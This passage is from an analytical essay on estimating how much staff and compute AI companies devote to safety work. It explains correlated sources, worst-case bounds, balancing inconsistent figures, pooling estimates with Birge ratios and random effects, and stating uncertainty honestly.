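Even if the New Yorker's sources were all new people, they could have made the same mistakes as Fortune's. They worked with the same small team, may have heard the same numbers in the same meetings, and may share a grievance. Statisticians express this dependence as a correlation, r, between the sources' errors. It is 0 if one source's error says nothing about another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. If n sources are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation, their average is only as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent sources:

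effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Six sources with r = 0.6 give 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 6 / 4, so they count as 1.5.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Six sources count as | Twelve sources count as | Limit, however many sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | None |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies the formula to scientific findings that share a method. It notes that with r = 0.1, the effective number is about ten whether researchers run 100 trials or 1,000. With r = 0.6, 100 insiders would count as fewer than two independent ones.

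Articles that repeat another article have a correlation of almost 1 with it, so the analyst can remove them before using the formula. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes a model of expert forecasts that has the same effect. When N experts are completely redundant, the model gives each of them 1/N of the weight that one expert would have alone, which is the same fractional rule used for people and payments.

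Researchers can measure r directly when they know the right answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared trusted answers with the decisions of ten AI models that judged which of two responses was better. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three of the most capable models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies can therefore make correlated errors, and the same may be true of insiders who speak to different newspapers.

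Hossain and colleagues also found that weaker judges could add a lot of independent information. Adding five less accurate models to six of the most capable ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different errors. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three capable models from different companies. The effective number measures independence, so analysts need to assess reliability separately.

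### Judging the correlation of anonymous sources

Analysts have no trusted answers to check anonymous insiders against, because nobody would need their testimony if OpenAI had published the team's compute. Analysts can't infer r from the insiders' agreement either, since sources can agree when they are all right or when they all repeat the same mistake.

It is easier to estimate the sizes of the errors that sources share and the errors that are their own. If the two kinds are unrelated, then:

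r = shared error² / (shared error² + own error²)

Suppose six insiders estimate their team's share of compute. They all rely on one colleague's figure for the company's total, which is typically wrong by 30%, and each adds an error of about 25% from memory. The correlation between any two insiders' errors, r, is then 30² / (30² + 25²), or about 0.6. One insider's estimate would typically be off by 39%, and the average of all six by 32%. If their errors were independent, the average would typically be off by only 16%.

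The size of the shared error depends on how the sources got their information. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who base their advice on the same dataset, and models each such source as having a separately garbled version of one original signal. r is close to 1 if each insider passes on a colleague's figure unchanged, and lower if they combine it with what they saw themselves.

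For some claims, the insiders' evidence was largely first-hand. A researcher whose experiment stalled for lack of chips knows about the shortage without being told. Kahn's sources said that McGrew told the team about the refusals of extra compute, so several people may know of a refusal from one announcement, though an announcement from the executive responsible is a good source. The New Yorker's range of 1–2% is the most likely to have a single origin, since calculating it requires a figure for the whole company's compute. If one team leader worked it out and told the others, four people could repeat it sincerely but would count as one source.

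Reporters could help by saying, without identifying anyone, how many sources saw the quarterly budget themselves, whether a percentage came from a document or from conversation, and whether any of the sources had spoken to another publication. They could also ask each source how they know a figure before mentioning what others have said.

Without such details, an analyst can try a range of values. Six insiders count as 2.4 independent sources if r is 0.3, and as 1.1 if r is 0.9. With six more people who have the same connections, those figures would be only 2.8 and 1.1. A single cloud invoice or usage log would probably add more, because its errors would have little to do with what the team's members remembered or heard from each other.

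## Setting lower and upper bounds

Even after an analyst removes every duplicate, some employees' public profiles don't show whether they work on safety. The analyst can either guess or use the known facts to calculate the lowest and highest share of staff who could work on safety.

Economists call the study of such ranges partial identification, and Charles Manski of Northwestern University began developing it formally in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) calls a quantity partially identified when data and assumptions confine it to a range narrower than logic alone allows but wider than a single value. Manski first works out what the data imply without any assumption about the missing data, then adds assumptions and looks at how much each one narrows the range.

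More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a search that covered twice as many employees would find about twice as many empty profiles.

### Worst-case bounds on the staff share

Glass.ai's search found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four companies. Assume for now that all 373 really work on safety. Suppose also that the search couldn't classify 2,000 of the others (an invented number), and that the remaining 8,627 clearly do something else. The safety share of staff then has two parts:

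safety share = (safety share of classifiable staff × their share of all staff) + (safety share of unclassifiable staff × their share of all staff)

The first part is 373 out of 9,000, or 4.1%, times 81.8%, which comes to 3.4%. In the second part, the analyst knows that unclassifiable staff are 18.2% of the total, but the share of them who work on safety could be anything from none to all. This gives two bounds:

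lower bound = confirmed safety staff / all staff = 373 / 11,000 = 3.4%

upper bound = (confirmed safety staff + unclassifiable staff) / all staff = 2,373 / 11,000 = 21.6%

These are called worst-case bounds because, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, they rest on no assumptions about the missing data and so give the widest range consistent with what the researcher observed. They are 18.2 percentage points apart, which is the share of staff who could not be classified. Manski shows that the gap always equals this share, so an analyst can know how wide the range will be before calculating either bound.

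Olson wrote that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error next to the money going into more powerful systems. That fits the lower bound of 3.4% but not the upper bound of 21.6%, so on these numbers her conclusion depends on how many of the 2,000 unclassifiable people work on safety.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

| Assumption about the 2,000 unclassifiable staff | Lowest safety share | Highest safety share |
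|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 21.6% |
| At most half work on safety | 3.4% | 12.5% |
| At most a tenth work on safety | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Between a fiftieth and a tenth work on safety | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| The same share works on safety as among classifiable staff | 4.1% | 4.1% |

If we assume that at most a tenth of the 2,000 work on safety, they add no more than 200 people to the 373, and the upper bound falls from 21.6% to 5.2%. The precision of the 3.4% to 5.2% range therefore comes almost entirely from this assumption rather than from the search. Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: inferences become less credible as their assumptions get stronger.

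The last assumption in the table, which statisticians call "missing at random", is strong enough to produce a single number. It means that having an unclassifiable profile has nothing to do with whether someone works on safety. This is hard to believe because salespeople and lawyers usually have clear job titles, so most people with vague ones are probably technical staff, who are more likely to work on safety. If all 373 safety staff came from a group of 3,000 classifiable technical staff, they would make up 12.4% of that group. Applying that rate to the 2,000 unclassifiable profiles would add 249 people and raise safety's total share to 5.7%, above the 5.2% limit. So "at most a tenth" isn't an obviously safe assumption either.

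The search can't test these assumptions because it produced no information about the 2,000. But an assumption about the whole workforce can conflict with the data. For example, the assumption that fewer than 3% of all staff work on safety is wrong, because the confirmed safety staff alone make up 3.4%. Manski likewise argues that evidence can sometimes refute an assumption about the whole population, but not one about the missing data.

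To support the limit of a tenth, an analyst needs new evidence about the unclassifiable people. Manski's *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* notes that richer data can ease the conflict between strong and credible conclusions. The analyst could pick 29 of the 2,000 at random and find out, from them or their former colleagues, what they work on. If a tenth or more of the 2,000 worked on safety, the chance of finding no safety staff among the 29 would be less than 5%. If two people in the sample did work on safety, the sample would need 61 people to give the same confidence.

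People who don't reply recreate the original problem. If six of the 61 didn't reply, the analyst would have to allow for all six being safety researchers. With the two known ones, that would make eight out of 61, or 13%, and the sample would no longer support the assumption. Someone with internal access, such as the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to admit, could avoid this by classifying staff from the company's records.

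Some of the 373 may not belong on the list, which lowers the lower bound:

lower bound = (confirmed safety staff − largest possible number of mistakes) / all staff

If up to a tenth of the 373 are mistakes, the lower bound falls from 3.4% to 3.1%. If up to 328 are, as in the most pessimistic earlier error-rate scenario, it falls to 0.4%. If the analyst knows nothing about the accuracy of the list, it falls to zero. The upper bound stays at 21.6% in all three cases, since the list might contain no mistakes. It falls only if the analyst knows that some people don't belong on the list. For example, if the analyst knew that at least 30 of the 373 were outside bug bounty participants, the upper bound would be 21.3%.

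Uncertainty about the bounds also affects comparisons between companies. Suppose Anthropic had 3,000 employees, with 119 confirmed safety staff and 500 unclassifiable people, while the other three companies together had 8,000 employees, with 254 confirmed safety staff and 1,500 unclassifiable people. The safety share would be between 4.0% and 20.6% at Anthropic, and between 3.2% and 21.9% at the others. Anthropic's share could be anywhere from 18 percentage points lower to 17 points higher than the others'. Its higher share of confirmed safety staff doesn't establish that its total safety share is higher unless the unclassifiable people at all four companies do similar work.

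### Accounting constraints

Some bounds follow from arithmetic. A part can't exceed the whole, and categories that cover everything without overlapping must sum to the total. Analysts can apply these constraints without trusting a company's motives, though they still have to trust the figures they use.

One safety team's resources set a lower bound on the whole company's investment in safety. If the former OpenAI staff who spoke to the New Yorker were right that the Superalignment team had 1–2% of the company's compute, and if that team's work counts as safety, then at least 1% of OpenAI's compute went to safety at the time. Their estimate doesn't set an upper bound, because other teams also worked on safety.

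An outsider can set an upper bound on safety's share of compute by subtracting the shares known to go to other uses. In Dean and Larsen's invented example of a company that has slowed its capabilities research, serving customers takes 51% of all compute, so safety can take at most 49%. If the outsider also knew that 7% of the compute sat idle, as in Dean and Larsen's other example, the limit would fall to 42%. Capabilities research takes 20% in the first example, and subtracting that too would lower the limit to 22%. This is twice the actual figure of 11% for research that Dean and Larsen classify as non-capabilities, but an outsider could calculate it without seeing any safety projects.

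Subtraction gives a valid upper bound only if every category is a share of the same total. Epoch AI estimates the computing power that each developer uses for research, development and running models, which differs from the capacity the developer owns. Subtracting customers' share of the compute in use from a total that includes idle chips would give the wrong remainder. The analyst also has to decide whether to count monitoring for misuse as safety. If it counts and some of it runs on the chips that serve customers, the customers' 51% includes some safety compute, and the upper bound of 49% is too low.

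The same constraint can recover a missing staff figure. Olson's column, as Mint reprinted it, gave 254 safety staff for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a blog post about the column, mentions about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If both figures are right, Google DeepMind had about 50, or between 41 and 62 if "about 200" means 190 to 210. OpenAI, where McAleese had found only 15 people, would then account for about nine tenths of the gap between Glass.ai's and McAleese's combined counts for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mentat was summarising Olson's column, so an analyst should check its figures against the original before relying on the result.

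### Balancing figures that don't add up

When a company's figures break an accounting constraint, at least one of them is wrong. National statisticians regularly have this problem because they measure the same economy by income, expenditure and production, and the totals never quite match. *The Precision of National Income Estimates* (Stone, Champernowne and Meade, 1942) introduced a method for adjusting the figures until they satisfy the constraints, with the smallest changes made to the most reliable figures.

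In the simplest case, the total is known exactly and the errors in the figures are unrelated. The adjustment to each figure is then:

adjustment = (known total − reported total) × error² / sum of all errors²

Here "error" means the typical size of the mistake in that figure. Suppose a company's cloud invoices show 100 million chip-hours, but its departments report 106 million:

| Use | Reported (millions) | Typical error | Adjustment | Balanced figure |
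|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 5 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Other research | 54 | 2 | −4 | 50 |
| Customers and idle chips | 47 | 1 | −1 | 46 |

The squared errors are 1, 4 and 1, totaling 6. Balancing therefore subtracts four sixths of the excess 6 million chip-hours from other research. That figure is twice as uncertain as each of the others, so its correction is four times as large. Balancing lowers safety's share of research compute from 8.5% to 7.4%.

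The result depends heavily on the error estimates. If the analyst judged the typical error for safety research to be 2 million chip-hours instead of 1 million, the balanced figure would be 2.3 million instead of 4 million. Even for national accounts, most applied work has relied on subjective judgements of reliability, as a Bank of England paper, *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts*, notes. *A Balanced System of National Accounts for the United Kingdom* (1984) used such judgements to reconcile 262 accounts for 1975. An analyst of AI companies would have less information than these economists had, and should publish the assumed errors along with the balanced figures.

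Balancing is also the wrong way to fix a mistake the analyst can find. If two departments reported the same 6 million chip-hours of misuse monitoring, the analyst should delete the duplicate and leave the other figures alone.

An analyst who doesn't want to settle on single values can apply the constraint to ranges instead. If each figure could be off by up to twice its typical error, safety research would account for 3 to 7 million chip-hours, other research for 50 to 58 million, and customers and idle chips for 45 to 49 million. The last two account for at least 95 million of the 100 million total, leaving at most 5 million for safety research. This narrows the safety range to 3 to 5 million without the analyst having to judge which department's figure is most reliable.

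### Keeping the overlap

If several sources give valid bounds on the same quantity, the true value must lie where they overlap. Manski illustrates this with three clinicians whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The range of 0.4 to 0.7 is the narrowest, yet the result would be the same without it. An analyst therefore shouldn't discard a source just because its range is wide. For example, a leaked budget that proved only that safety received at least 5% of compute would narrow an estimate of 1% to 6% to between 5% and 6%.

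When the ranges do not overlap, the assumption that they describe the same thing must be false, as Manski shows for his own setting. One of the bounds may be wrong, or the sources may define the target quantity differently.

Two counts of Anthropic's safety staff, for example, give ranges that don't overlap. McAleese estimated 40 people in September 2025, and one of his readers thought he was undercounting by 50 to 100%, which would put the upper bound at 80. Glass.ai found 119 people six months later, which is a lower bound if all of them belong on the list. So the staff grew, McAleese missed more people than his reader thought, some of the 119 don't belong, or the two counts used different definitions.

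An analyst can also ask how far an assumption must be relaxed before the ranges meet. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) calls the smallest sufficient change the falsification point. Here, the analyst could relax the assumption that the number of safety staff stayed constant. If it grew by 49% over the six months, from 80 to 119, the ranges would just meet. That growth is plausible, since Anthropic's whole workforce was growing by about 60% every six months.

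At 60% growth, McAleese's range becomes 64 to 128, and the overlap is 119 to 128. The overlap is narrow because the two ranges barely meet, not because the estimates are precise. If the safety teams had grown by 45% instead, the ranges wouldn't overlap. The two counts also define safety staff differently, so an analyst shouldn't report 119 to 128 as an estimate of Anthropic's safety staff. When two wide ranges overlap this narrowly, analysts have good reason to check the definitions again.

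### Whether wide bounds are any use

Critics often object that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. In the 1950s, the statistician William Cochran applied such bounds to surveys with missing answers, but according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), he abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. Manski replies that if credible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like. He also argues that people who disagree about stronger assumptions can often agree on the range.

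Whether the range is too wide depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a government wants at least a third of staff at the four companies to work on safety. The upper bound of 21.6%, which counts all 2,000 unclassifiable people as safety researchers, shows that the companies miss this target. The conclusion would still hold with up to 3,293 unclassifiable people, so the analyst doesn't need to know their exact number.

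But this result is for the four companies combined, so at least one of them must miss the target, while another could still meet it. If Anthropic had 3,000 employees, it would need 1,000 safety staff. It has 119 confirmed, so at least 881 of its unclassifiable employees would also have to work on safety. If it had fewer than 881 unclassifiable employees, it would miss the target.

Anthropic's compute disclosure is enough to judge one version of a one-third target but not another. Soni reports that the disclosed figure, 6% of research compute, excludes work that advanced safety and capability equally. If the target is for a third of research compute to go to work with no capability benefit at all, the 6% is an upper bound, because it may include projects with some capability benefit. Anthropic therefore missed that target in the week it reported.

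If the target also counts work that serves safety and capabilities equally, the 6% becomes a lower bound. Such work would have to take up another 27% of research compute for Anthropic to meet the target, which seems unlikely but is consistent with the 6% figure. Anthropic could show that it missed the target, without describing any safety project, by showing that more than two thirds of its research compute went to work that mainly advanced capabilities.

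The bounds also depend on whether safety is measured as a share of all compute or of research compute. At the company in Dean and Larsen's example of slower development, customers and capabilities research leave only about 29% of all compute, so safety can't reach a third of the total. But non-capabilities research uses 11% of all compute and capabilities research uses at most 20%, so non-capabilities research makes up at least 35% of research compute. If all non-capabilities research counts as safety, the company would meet a target of a third of research compute.

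Bounds of 3.4% to 21.6% don't show whether the four companies meet a target of 10% of staff, but the government can still choose sensibly between ordering an audit and doing nothing. Manski recommends the minimax-regret criterion, which means choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how far the result falls short of what the best possible decision would have achieved. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $5 million if the companies are below 10%. If the government orders the audit and the companies are above 10%, its regret is the $1 million it wasted. If it does nothing and they are below, it loses $5 million when it could have spent $1 million, so its regret is $4 million. The audit has the smaller worst-case regret, and would at any cost below $2.5 million.

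## Combining estimates and stating the uncertainty

Bounds rule out some values but don't show which of the remaining ones are more likely. An analyst with several estimates of one quantity can sometimes learn more by pooling them, which means taking their weighted average and calculating how far off it is likely to be. Any set of numbers can be averaged, so the analyst first has to check that the result would be meaningful.

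### When to pool

Analysts can only combine estimates of the same quantity. McAleese's count of 40 safety staff at Anthropic and Glass.ai's count of 119 are six months apart and use different definitions of safety staff, so their average, about 80, doesn't estimate the number of staff under either definition.

The analyst also needs to know which way each estimate is likely to be wrong. Suppose three searches of a company's staff profiles find 50, 60 and 70 safety staff, and each search misses some people but never includes anyone by mistake. The company then has at least 70 safety staff, so the average of 60 is too low, and averaging in more searches of this kind wouldn't fix that. If the analyst knows roughly how large a bias is, it is best to correct the estimate before pooling it. If they know only its direction, the estimate is better used as a bound. If they don't know even the direction,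 they have to allow for a larger error both ways.

Source dependence matters too, so the calculation should use the effective number of sources, not the number of people who gave an estimate.

Public figures on AI companies rarely meet all these conditions. For OpenAI, Kokotajlo counted about 16 people working on the risks of future AGI in August 2024, and McAleese counted 15 technical safety specialists in September 2025. Because the two counts use different definitions and dates, their agreement may be a coincidence. Pooling them would produce a precise number, but it would be unclear what that number measured.

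### Three estimates of one share

An invented example shows how to pool estimates that qualify. Brindle AI spends $6 billion a year on research compute, and its total safety spending depends more on the share of that compute used for safety than on any other input. Nobody has published an audited figure for that share, but three sources estimate it for the same year using the same definition. A former employee says 3%, an outside analyst calculates 6%, and the company reports 12%. Each estimate has a standard error of a factor of 1.5, so the 6% estimate alone would imply about a two-thirds chance that the true share is between 4% and 9%.

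The ordinary average of 3%, 6% and 12% is 7%. But outsiders produce these estimates by multiplying uncertain inputs, such as chip numbers and prices, so an estimate that is half the true value is as far off as one that is double. By that measure, 3% and 12% are equally far from 6%. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and converts the result back to a percentage, treats them equally and gives 6%. The choice of average matters more when the estimates are further apart. For 1% and 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5% and the geometric mean is about 7%.

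Logarithmic averaging can't be used when an estimate is zero, and it works badly for large shares, because the true share can't be double an estimate of 60%. Neither problem arises for Brindle.

More accurate estimates should count for more, so the usual method is to weight each one by the inverse of its squared error, or variance:

weight = 1 / (ln error factor)²

ln pooled estimate = sum of (weight × ln estimate) / sum of weights

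standard error = 1 / √(sum of weights)

An estimate with an error factor of 1.2 gets about five times the weight of one with a factor of 1.5. Brindle's three estimates have equal weights, and the standard error of their average is 0.41 / √3, or 0.23, on the logarithmic scale. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, a factor of 1.58, and runs from 3.8% to 9.5%.

Two of the three sources are outside this range. This can happen because the range describes the average and not the individual estimates, but it suggests that the stated errors are too small. If each source had an error factor of 1.5, the three would differ this much only about 5% of the time.

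### Widening the range

Physicists often have this problem. Laboratories that measure the gravitational constant, for example, report results that differ by more than their stated errors. In 1932 the physicist Raymond Birge suggested a remedy, which *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) describes in two steps. The analyst first multiplies all the errors by a number large enough to make the results consistent, and then takes the weighted average. This number is the Birge ratio:

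Birge ratio = √[ sum of ((ln estimate − ln average)² / error²) / (n − 1) ]

If the stated errors are right, the ratio should be close to 1. For Brindle, the 3% and the 12% each differ from the average by 0.69 on the logarithmic scale, and the 6% equals it. The sum is 2 × 0.69² / 0.41², or 5.8. Dividing by 2 and taking the square root gives a ratio of about 1.7. Multiplying the standard error by this ratio widens the 95% range to 2.7%–13.1%.

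The estimated range for Brindle's safety spending, including $68 million for staff, widens from about $300 million to $640 million to about $230 million to $860 million, which makes it less precise but more credible.

According to *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* (2024), the Birge ratio is central to the methods of the Particle Data Group and of the CODATA group that recommends values for the fundamental constants. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (2020) shows that the ratio is the most probable correction if all the sources misjudged their errors by the same unknown factor. That assumption is more plausible for three laboratories with similar equipment than for a former employee, an outside analyst and a company's press office.

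A random-effects model assumes that each source deviates from the truth by its own amount, on top of its stated error, and estimates the typical size of these deviations from the spread of the results. *Bayesian model selection* (2021) reports that medical researchers generally prefer this approach, while physicists and chemists prefer the Birge ratio. For Brindle, the two methods give the same range because all three stated errors are equal.

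The Birge ratio and random effects give different results when one source claims to be more precise than the others. Suppose the former employee's 3% had an error factor of only 1.2. With the Birge ratio, that estimate keeps 71% of the total weight, and the pooled share is 4.0%, with a range of 2.0% to 8.2%. With random effects, its weight drops to 39%, and the pooled share is 5.7%, with a range of 2.4% to 13.4%. The random-effects result is more sensible here, because someone who is sure of a figure can still be wrong about it. *Bayesian model selection* also cites numerical tests in which random effects estimated the average well even when the Birge assumption was true, while the Birge approach could be unreliable when the random-effects assumption was true.

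Neither method uses what the analyst knows about the sources. A Bayesian model with a bias term for each source does:

ln estimate = ln true share + bias of this source + random error

Before looking at the numbers, the analyst decides how biased each source is likely to be and how uncertain that judgement is. If the analyst expects the company to overstate its share by a factor of two, and the other two sources to have no particular bias, the corrected estimates are 3%, 6% and 6%. If the analyst instead expects the former employee to understate it by a factor of two, the corrected estimates are 6%, 6% and 12%. In the table below, each judgement about bias is uncertain by a factor of 1.5.

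| Method | Pooled share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average with the stated errors | 6% | 3.8% to 9.5% |
| Birge ratio | 6% | 2.7% to 13.1% |
| Random effects | 6% | 2.7% to 13.1% |
| Bias terms, company expected to overstate twofold | 4.8% | 2.5% to 9.1% |
| Bias terms, employee expected to understate twofold | 7.6% | 4.0% to 14.5% |

### What three estimates can't settle

Brindle's three estimates can't show which of the two bias judgements is right, because the model has four unknowns (the true share and three biases) and only three observations. If all three sources overstated the share by the same factor, they would agree just as well as if none did. The bias terms are still worth using because the analyst has to write down opinions about the sources that would otherwise affect the result without being stated, and a reader who disagrees can change them.

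Three estimates also provide very little information about how large the unexplained spread is. The random-effects model's best estimate is that each source has an extra error factor of about 1.75, but the 95% range runs from 1, meaning no extra error, to more than 70.

The Birge ratio has the same weakness. *A simple tool for weighted averaging of inconsistent data sets* gives a Bayesian version that multiplies the ratio by √((n − 1) / (n − 3)). This increases it by 13% with ten estimates and 73% with four, but with three the formula divides by zero. Student's t distribution, the standard correction when a spread comes from very few observations, still gives a range for three estimates, from 1.1% to 34%. So even 2.7% to 13.1% is too narrow unless the analyst has other reasons to think the sources aren't wildly wrong.

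Three estimates are also too few to show whether the errors needed widening. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* recommends comparing each model's probability given the data, and averaging over the models if none is clearly best. Brindle's data favor errors 1.7 times as large as stated over the stated errors by a factor of only 2.3. An analyst who initially thought the two equally likely would still give the stated errors about a 30% chance of being right.

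Shared errors make disagreement between sources more surprising, because such sources should agree more closely than independent ones. If the errors of Brindle's three sources had a correlation of 0.5, their disagreement would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time instead of 5%. *Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* suggests how to extend the Birge ratio to correlated data, and a calculation along those lines gives Brindle a range of roughly 1.2% to 29%. But close agreement between dependent sources does not justify narrowing a range, even if the Birge ratio is below 1.

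*Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* argues that measures such as the Birge ratio aren't the most informative way to judge progress on a disputed quantity. That seems right for safety shares too. When two estimates differ by a factor of four, spending a day asking the sources what they counted is usually more useful than looking for a better formula.

### Anthropic's figures side by side

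Anthropic is the company with the most public evidence in 2026, and outsiders can describe its safety work by staff, research compute and publications.

| Evidence | Result | Share of what | Period | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai's staff count | 119 people, or 4% to 6% | All staff | March 2026 | Too low if the search missed people, too high if it misread job titles |
| Anthropic's disclosure | About 6% | Research compute | One week in July 2026 | Too low if evenly split work should count, too high if only pure safety work should |
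| Study of blog posts | A falling share | Posts on Anthropic's main research page | 2021 to 2025 | Too low because it leaves out the alignment blog, too high as a guide to research because companies hide capability work |

Source dependence is a minor problem for these three estimates because their errors are largely unrelated. But they fail the first condition for pooling because they measure different resources over different periods. An analyst should report them side by side without combining them.

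Safety's shares of staff and research compute are both 6% only because they are measured on different bases, so the match doesn't confirm either estimate. The staff figure is a share of everyone at the company, including salespeople and lawyers, while the compute figure leaves out the chips that serve customers. If half of Anthropic's compute went to research, safety would account for 4% to 6% of all staff and about 3% of all compute. If a third of its employees were researchers, and all 119 safety staff were among them, safety would account for 12% to 18% of research staff and 6% of research compute. Under these assumptions, safety's share of staff is larger than its share of compute on either base.

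Under those assumptions, the average safety researcher used 30% to 50% as much compute as the average researcher on other projects. This could be because some safety research depends more on people than on chips, as Anthropic has remarked. Managers may also have refused safety teams' requests for more compute, as former OpenAI staff say happened there, or many of the 119 may do security or policy work that needs no experiments. Analysts can't tell which explanation is right from the shares alone, but they could with records of how much compute each team requested and received. If Anthropic is right that 119 is far too low, the 6% of compute was spread over even more people.

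A simple average of the staff and compute shares would also weight them incorrectly, because Anthropic spends much more on compute than on people. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its roughly 5,300 employees cost an average of $400,000 a year, they cost about $530 million a quarter, or 5% of the combined total. With 6% of staff and 3% of compute going to safety, the safety share of that total would be about 3.1%, compared with 4.5% from a simple average. The 3.1% is only illustrative because its inputs come from different months.

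The decline in published safety posts doesn't show that Anthropic's safety effort fell. The study ended in 2025 and missed an entire blog, and the staff and compute figures each cover a single date or week, so they provide no trend to compare with the decline in posts. Even a second staff count might not show a clear trend. As Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in late November 2026 that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. Adding 100 to Glass.ai's count of 119 would raise it by 84%, but the share of all employees would fall from about 6% (119 of 2,000) to 4.1% (219 of 5,300). Some of the people who moved are probably securing computer systems, which not every definition of safety work includes.

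The figures support only fairly modest conclusions. Under their authors' definitions, safety took up a small minority of both Anthropic's staff and its research compute in 2026. The staff share was probably larger than the compute share when both are measured against a similar base.

### Incredible certitude

Much of the trouble with such figures starts when someone reports them as exact. Manski calls this "incredible certitude" in policy analysis, using "incredible" literally to mean "not believable". In *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (Manski, 2019), he writes that analysts routinely make exact predictions and rarely express uncertainty, even though the predictions often depend on limited data and unsupported assumptions. He doesn't object to assumptions that an analyst states openly, only to leaving out the uncertainty.

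*Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (Manski, 2011) lists six practices that produce incredible certitude, and each could occur in estimates of safety investment. *Advice for the government on communicating uncertainty* (Jessica, 2022), a blog post about her talk to the US president's science advisers, describes "conventional certitude" as presenting a single estimate as if it were the truth, because people have always done so or because readers expect it. An example is writing that 3.4% of staff at four AI companies work on safety, without giving a range.

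"Duelling certitudes" are contradictory claims that rest on different assumptions, each stated with full confidence. Manski sees them in the argument over climate change, where he says both mainstream and contrarian camps assert conclusions with more certainty than the science can support (Northwestern University, *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance*, 2026). Larkfield's 10% and its critic's 2% are also duelling certitudes if neither side gives a definition.

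An analyst engages in "wishful extrapolation" by multiplying one week's safety compute by 52 and calling the result a year's spending. "Illogical certitude" comes from a mistake in reasoning, such as concluding that Anthropic has a higher safety share than its competitors because more of its staff are confirmed safety researchers, even though the unclassified staff could reverse the order. "Conflating science and advocacy" means choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion already decided on. This is a particular danger with dual-purpose work, and the best protection is to choose the rule for counting that work before seeing the numbers. The sixth practice is "media overreach", in which news reports exaggerate what a study found.

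Adding a range to an estimate takes only a few extra words. People who write for the public reasonably object that readers want a number and may ignore a page of caveats, but "about 6%, and plausibly anywhere from 3% to 13%" would fit in an article's first sentence. Readers would then know that a new estimate of 8% isn't surprising.

### Reporting bounds, likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies have a formal standard for describing uncertain conclusions. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines each likelihood term as a range of probabilities. For example, "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95%, and "roughly even chance" means 45–55%. Without such definitions, one reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%.

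The directive separates likelihood, such as the chance that a company's safety share is below 10%, from confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is and how good the sources are. An analyst may think it very likely that a company devotes less than half of its compute to safety, but have low confidence in that judgement because it comes from one anonymous source. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

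But ODNI doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. The National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, found that the 2007 version of the directive didn't define them either, and that agencies used the terms inconsistently as a result. An analyst of AI companies should therefore give the reason along with the level. "Low confidence, because the only source is the company" is useful even to a reader who defines "low" differently.

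Analysts also need to distinguish bounds from probability ranges. If the assumptions behind the illustrative worst-case bounds of 3.4% and 21.6% hold, the true staff share must be between those figures, but there is no reason to think it is nearer the middle than the ends. A reader who mistook the bounds for a 95% range might take the midpoint, 12.5%, as the best guess without any evidence for it. In a 95% range, values near the middle are more likely, but there is also a one-in-twenty chance that the true value is outside the range, and a larger chance if the model is wrong.

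An estimate should have only as many digits as the evidence supports. Glass.ai's count of 373 divided by 11,000 is 3.39%, but Olson gave the workforce as "more than 11,000". If the workforce could be as large as 12,000, the share is between 3.1% and 3.4% before any counting errors, so the second decimal place is meaningless. When a share is uncertain by a factor of two, one digit is usually enough.

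ODNI also tells analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and say what new evidence would change the judgement. The money value of Anthropic's weekly safety compute shows why. The earlier figure of about $14 million was based on the second quarter's rate of spending. Using Josh You's figure for the third quarter instead, spread evenly over 13 weeks, gives about $23 million. Mid-July was early in a quarter when spending was rising, so the true value is probably somewhere between the two. More precise arithmetic would not have corrected the earlier figure, but a reader who knew the assumption could have updated it in a minute.

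Analysts should also list the less important assumptions, but give them less space. Twenty caveats in a row are nearly as unhelpful as none, because readers can't tell which ones could overturn the result. Changing each input in turn, as in the table of Brindle's costs, shows which one or two could overturn it.

### How the main estimates reported their own uncertainty

By these standards, none of the main public estimates deserves an A.

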